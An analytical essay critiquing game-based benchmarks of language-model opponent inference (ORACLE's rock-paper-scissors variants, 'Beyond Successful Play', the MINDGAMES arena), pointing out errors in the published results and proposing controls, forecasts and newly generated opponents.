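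The model's score for the same eight moves is therefore 67 per cent if a player shot while loading loses no points, as in the log, and zero if the player loses one point, as the general scoring rule implies.

Round 8 is also the only round that tests whether the model had worked out the cycle. In the printed session, the program never reports what happened in the last practice round, so the model had seen only seven of the opponent's eight actions. It could prepare for rounds 1 to 7 from memory, but it had to know the cycle to expect another two-bullet shot in round 8. With one bullet left, it couldn't win that round, but under the logged scoring it could have avoided a loss by loading or scouting. It shot instead and lost a point. This is slight evidence that it hadn't inferred the cycle, although it may have expected a one-bullet shot and hoped for a tie.

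Alternating between load and shoot would also earn two of a possible three points in eight rounds against the easy opponent that loads and defends but never shoots. A score of 67 per cent against either opponent is therefore weak evidence that an agent inferred the opponent's strategy.

### Learning after practice ends

Scores for individual rounds would help separate what an agent learned in practice from what it learns during the recorded game. RPS7 Cycle always opens with rock, for example, so an agent that remembers its practice game should win the first round every time, whereas a random throw would win it three times in seven. By round 8, an agent that had no practice has seen the whole cycle and can do just as well. Yin and colleagues report only totals, but they could calculate round-by-round scores from their logs.

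Some strategies are also easy to guess. RPS7 Cycle plays its actions in the order the rules list them: rock, paper, scissors, fire, water, air, sponge. After seeing the first three, a model might guess the rest from the prompt and win the last five rounds of an eight-round game without any practice. The inference would be correct, but it would rely largely on a hint that the model wouldn't get against most opponents. Shuffling the cycle would remove the hint.

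The prompt may also mislead models. In the printed session, the rules have an unfilled placeholder where the number of rounds should be, although the program gives the number once play begins. The rules also state that both players are trying to maximise their scores, but the opponent follows a fixed cycle.

### Errors in the published materials

Yin and colleagues' detailed results don't fit the claim that almost all models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fail to beat the rock-and-scissors opponent. After two exploration games, the 19 models average 61 per cent of the best possible score against it, while random play would score around 20 per cent. Fourteen models score at least 50 per cent, o1 scores 100 per cent, and only DeepSeek V3 scores zero.

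o3 scores 79 per cent. If the percentages are relative to the average best score, an agent that played scissors every time would do no better than this in about 8 per cent of sets of four ten-round games. o3 may therefore have found the best response and been somewhat unlucky. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 50 per cent. A perfect player would do that badly about once in a thousand sets.

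Yin and colleagues may have meant that most models fell short of the maximum, or they may have been describing a different run. Either way, this opponent is a less clear example of widespread failure than their claim suggests, and the results against it are weak evidence that the leading models ignored what they had seen in practice.

The labels for three Qwen models also differ between the summary table and the individual results. The table's average for Qwen3-235B matches the individual results listed under Qwen Plus, its average for Qwen Plus matches those under Qwen3-32B, and its average for Qwen3-32B matches those under Qwen3-235B. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen Plus averaged 31 or 59 per cent against the easy opponents after one exploration game. The same mismatch affects the results after two exploration games and those for the code task, but not those for circuits. It doesn't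 change the average over all models, but it makes any comparison among these three unreliable.

The reported results also contain smaller mismatches. In a table comparing theory with results, the best model scores 35 per cent against Comparing Cards Smart after one exploration game, but in the results for individual opponents, o3 scores 49 per cent.

The printed rules of the seven-action game contradict themselves on scissors against fire and give no result for scissors against air. Changing one word would fix both problems. If scissors beat air instead of fire, every action would beat three others and lose to three. The program that ran the games must have used some result for each case, and the scores depend on those results rather than on the printed rules. Yin and colleagues have made their code public, so other researchers can rerun the games with corrected rules.

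The description of RPS7 Beat Last is also incomplete. This opponent plays one of the three actions that beat the agent's last one, but the description doesn't specify how it chooses. Under the corrected rules, this doesn't affect the best possible score, because the agent always has an action that beats all three possible replies. For example, if the agent throws rock, the opponent may reply with paper, water or air, and sponge beats all of them.

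The missing result from the last practice round could matter more. If every session works this way, an eight-round exploration game shows the model only seven of the opponent's actions. An agent that tries all seven actions against RPS7 Mapping would then see at most six of the opponent's replies, one too few to learn the whole rule.

### Controls and repeated games

Testers can fix the errors in the materials with little work. To measure what practice contributes, they need to run more games, starting with a control for each opponent in which the agent gets no practice games. This control accounts for strategies the agent already knows and for what it learns during the scored game, since both would raise the score even without practice.

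Detecting small effects takes many recorded games. Suppose scores are percentages of the average best score, and the agent always plays scissors against the rock-and-scissors opponent. Its average score over four ten-round games would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points would take about 39 games, and to 5 points about 154. If scores varied this much both with and without practice, testers would need roughly 160 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point benefit from practice. Basing the percentage on the opponent's actual throws would greatly reduce the number of games needed.

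Running the same game again may not help. Yin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the model may play the same moves every time against a deterministic opponent. Testers would need to vary something, such as the length of the game, the wording of the prompt or the names of the actions.

Each repeat should also include new practice. Restarting the recorded game 20 times from the end of a single exploration game would take less computation, but it would show only how well the model uses that particular practice, and one lucky or unlucky experiment could affect all 20 results. Playing the 20 games one after another in a single conversation would make each game practice for the next.

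Testers also need a fixed rule for unusable answers, as in *Beyond Successful Play*. In 30 of 1,000 decisions as hider, Gemma 4 with thinking ran out of space before giving its move. The program then chose a move at random and kept the round in the results. Dropping those rounds could have made the model look better or worse, depending on which situations caused it to run out of space.

### Forecasts, plans and programs

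More games make the average score more precise, but they don't show what an agent expects its opponent to do. Testers can find that out by asking the agent to forecast the opponent's actions. *Beyond Successful Play* compares the forecasts with the opponent's true probabilities and also uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an action and the outcome (1 if the opponent took the action, 0 if it didn't).

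Comparing forecasts with the opponent's true odds takes far less data than scoring them against its moves. Suppose an opponent plays rock 70 per cent of the time. An agent that always forecasts 70 per cent has an average Brier score of 0.21, and one that always forecasts 50 per cent averages 0.25. The gap is small relative to the luck in each round, so it would take about 80 rounds to show that the first agent is better. Against the true odds, their squared errors are 0 and 0.04, so a single forecast from each is enough. Testers still need to try several situations, because an agent can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

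The main drawback is that asking for a forecast can change how a model plays, as apparently happened when Qwen2.5-32B had to explain itself in hide-and-seek. To avoid this, testers could copy the conversation before each move, ask for the forecast in the copy, and then discard the copy, leaving the original game unaffected. This would require one extra answer per round.

Testers can also give every model the same fixed history. This makes forecasts directly comparable, but it doesn't test exploration, since someone else chose the moves. One compromise is to let each model play its own exploration games and then give all models the same new situations to forecast. A model that explored well should forecast these better.

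A test without feedback would stop agents from learning during the recorded game. Yin and colleagues note that deleting completed test items from the conversation would prevent a fair comparison with people, who can't erase their memories. In a game, testers could instead ask both agents and people for their full list of moves before the first round. If the opponent never moves at random, a player who knows its strategy can work out all its replies in advance, so committing to a plan wouldn't put the player at a disadvantage.

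However, an agent could submit a winning sequence memorised from practice. To prevent this, testers could choose its first two or three moves and ask it to plan the rest. Its practice record would then no longer match the game, and against a reactive opponent it would have to use the rule. Committing to moves in advance handicaps the agent only when the opponent's random choices affect what the agent should do next, as they may in ORACLE's card game with shuffled piles.

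Asking for the strategy as code also tests programming skill, and Yin and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work with their rule of allowing several attempts at each test item. A more serious problem is that the result depends on which histories the code is tested on. Take the earlier opponent that plays rock until the agent completes a secret sequence of five throws. Random play triggers a visible change in at most 2 per cent of ten-round games, so a program that always answers "rock" would predict every action correctly in at least 98 per cent of them, despite omitting the most important part of the rule. The test needs histories that reach each part of the strategy, which testers can pick because they know the rule.

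### New opponents

Later models may have read about the published opponents, so testers could generate new ones for each test. An opponent like RPS7 Mapping needs one reply to each of seven actions, which allows 7⁷ = 823,543 different reply tables. A model that knew about this kind of opponent would still have to work out which table it faced.

Testers could also rule out reply tables that an agent can beat by repeating one action. Under the corrected rules, each action beats three of the seven possible replies. For repetition never to win, the reply to each action must be one of the four that the action doesn't beat, which leaves 4⁷ = 16,384 tables. An agent that knew the table could still win every round after the first. Before using one of these opponents, testers should run other simple programs against it, such as one that alternates between two actions.

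Random tables are less suited to testing whether a model can think of an unfamiliar kind of rule, because every opponent has the same form. Yin and colleagues' system for turning written descriptions into programs could produce more varied opponents, but someone would have to check that each program is correct and that an agent can learn its rule from the practice games available. Language models might also keep proposing similar strategies.

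A test can also use an opponent that is neither familiar nor wholly new. *Beyond Successful Play* trained models on games against programs up to level 2, then tested them against an unseen level-3 program. This shows whether what they learned carries over to deeper reasoning of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about opponents that work in a completely different way.

### Live arenas

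*MINDGAMES* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to ORACLE. It describes a live arena in which agents play one another and a rating system ranks them by their results. The arena ran as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, with 944 agents from 76 teams. They played Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, in which players have hidden roles and try to deceive each other.

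The arena uses the TrueSkill rating system, which represents each agent's skill as a bell curve. Every agent starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. Beating a highly rated agent raises the mean more than beating a weak one, and the standard deviation usually shrinks as the agent plays more games. For the final ranking, each agent had to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia or 30 of each of the other three games, far more than the four recorded games behind each of ORACLE's results.

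An arena rating depends on who else enters. Imagine a rock-paper-scissors arena in which six agents always throw rock, three always throw scissors and one always throws paper. If everyone plays everyone else once, the paper agent comes first with six wins and three losses. If the six rock agents leave, it comes last. The paper agent plays the same way in both cases and never learns anything about its opponents. A single rating can't show that each agent beats one type of opponent and loses to another.

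Ratings can also reward an agent for avoiding mistakes. Suppose a cautious agent never makes an illegal move, wins half of its completed games, and faces opponents that forfeit 20 per cent of the time. It wins 60 per cent of its games overall. A better strategist wins 60 per cent of its completed games against the same opponents but forfeits 15 per cent of the time, so it wins only 58 per cent overall. The cautious agent could therefore rank higher despite being worse at the game.

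According to *MINDGAMES*, a few agents in the competition made so many errors in Secret Mafia that the ranking may reflect how well the other agents survived those errors as much as how well they played. Codenames rankings also reflected both strategy and rule-following, while those for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma were easier to interpret. Reporting forfeits separately from completed games would help, but it wouldn't show whether an agent won by modelling its opponents.

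The competition had two stages, somewhat like practice followed by a recorded game. In an open first stage, developers could study the results and rewrite their agents. The organisers then reset the ratings and allowed no further changes. The developers could therefore do the learning, whereas in ORACLE the model itself has to learn from the exploration games, without a developer's help.

To make later results comparable, the organisers also released a fixed pool of opponents. They chose agents that ranked highly in the division for small open models and had caused few errors, and set a schedule that gives each new agent the same opponents and a balanced mix of roles. A rating against this pool no longer depends on who enters that month. But developers can now train against these opponents, and beating small models may be weak evidence of how an agent would do against stronger ones.

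An arena could test inference more directly by adding an exploration phase. An agent would play a few unrated games against an unnamed member of the pool, then a rated game against that opponent. It would also play rated games after practising against a different member. If the agent did better after practising against the opponent it would face, it must have learned something specific to that opponent and not just become better at the game.
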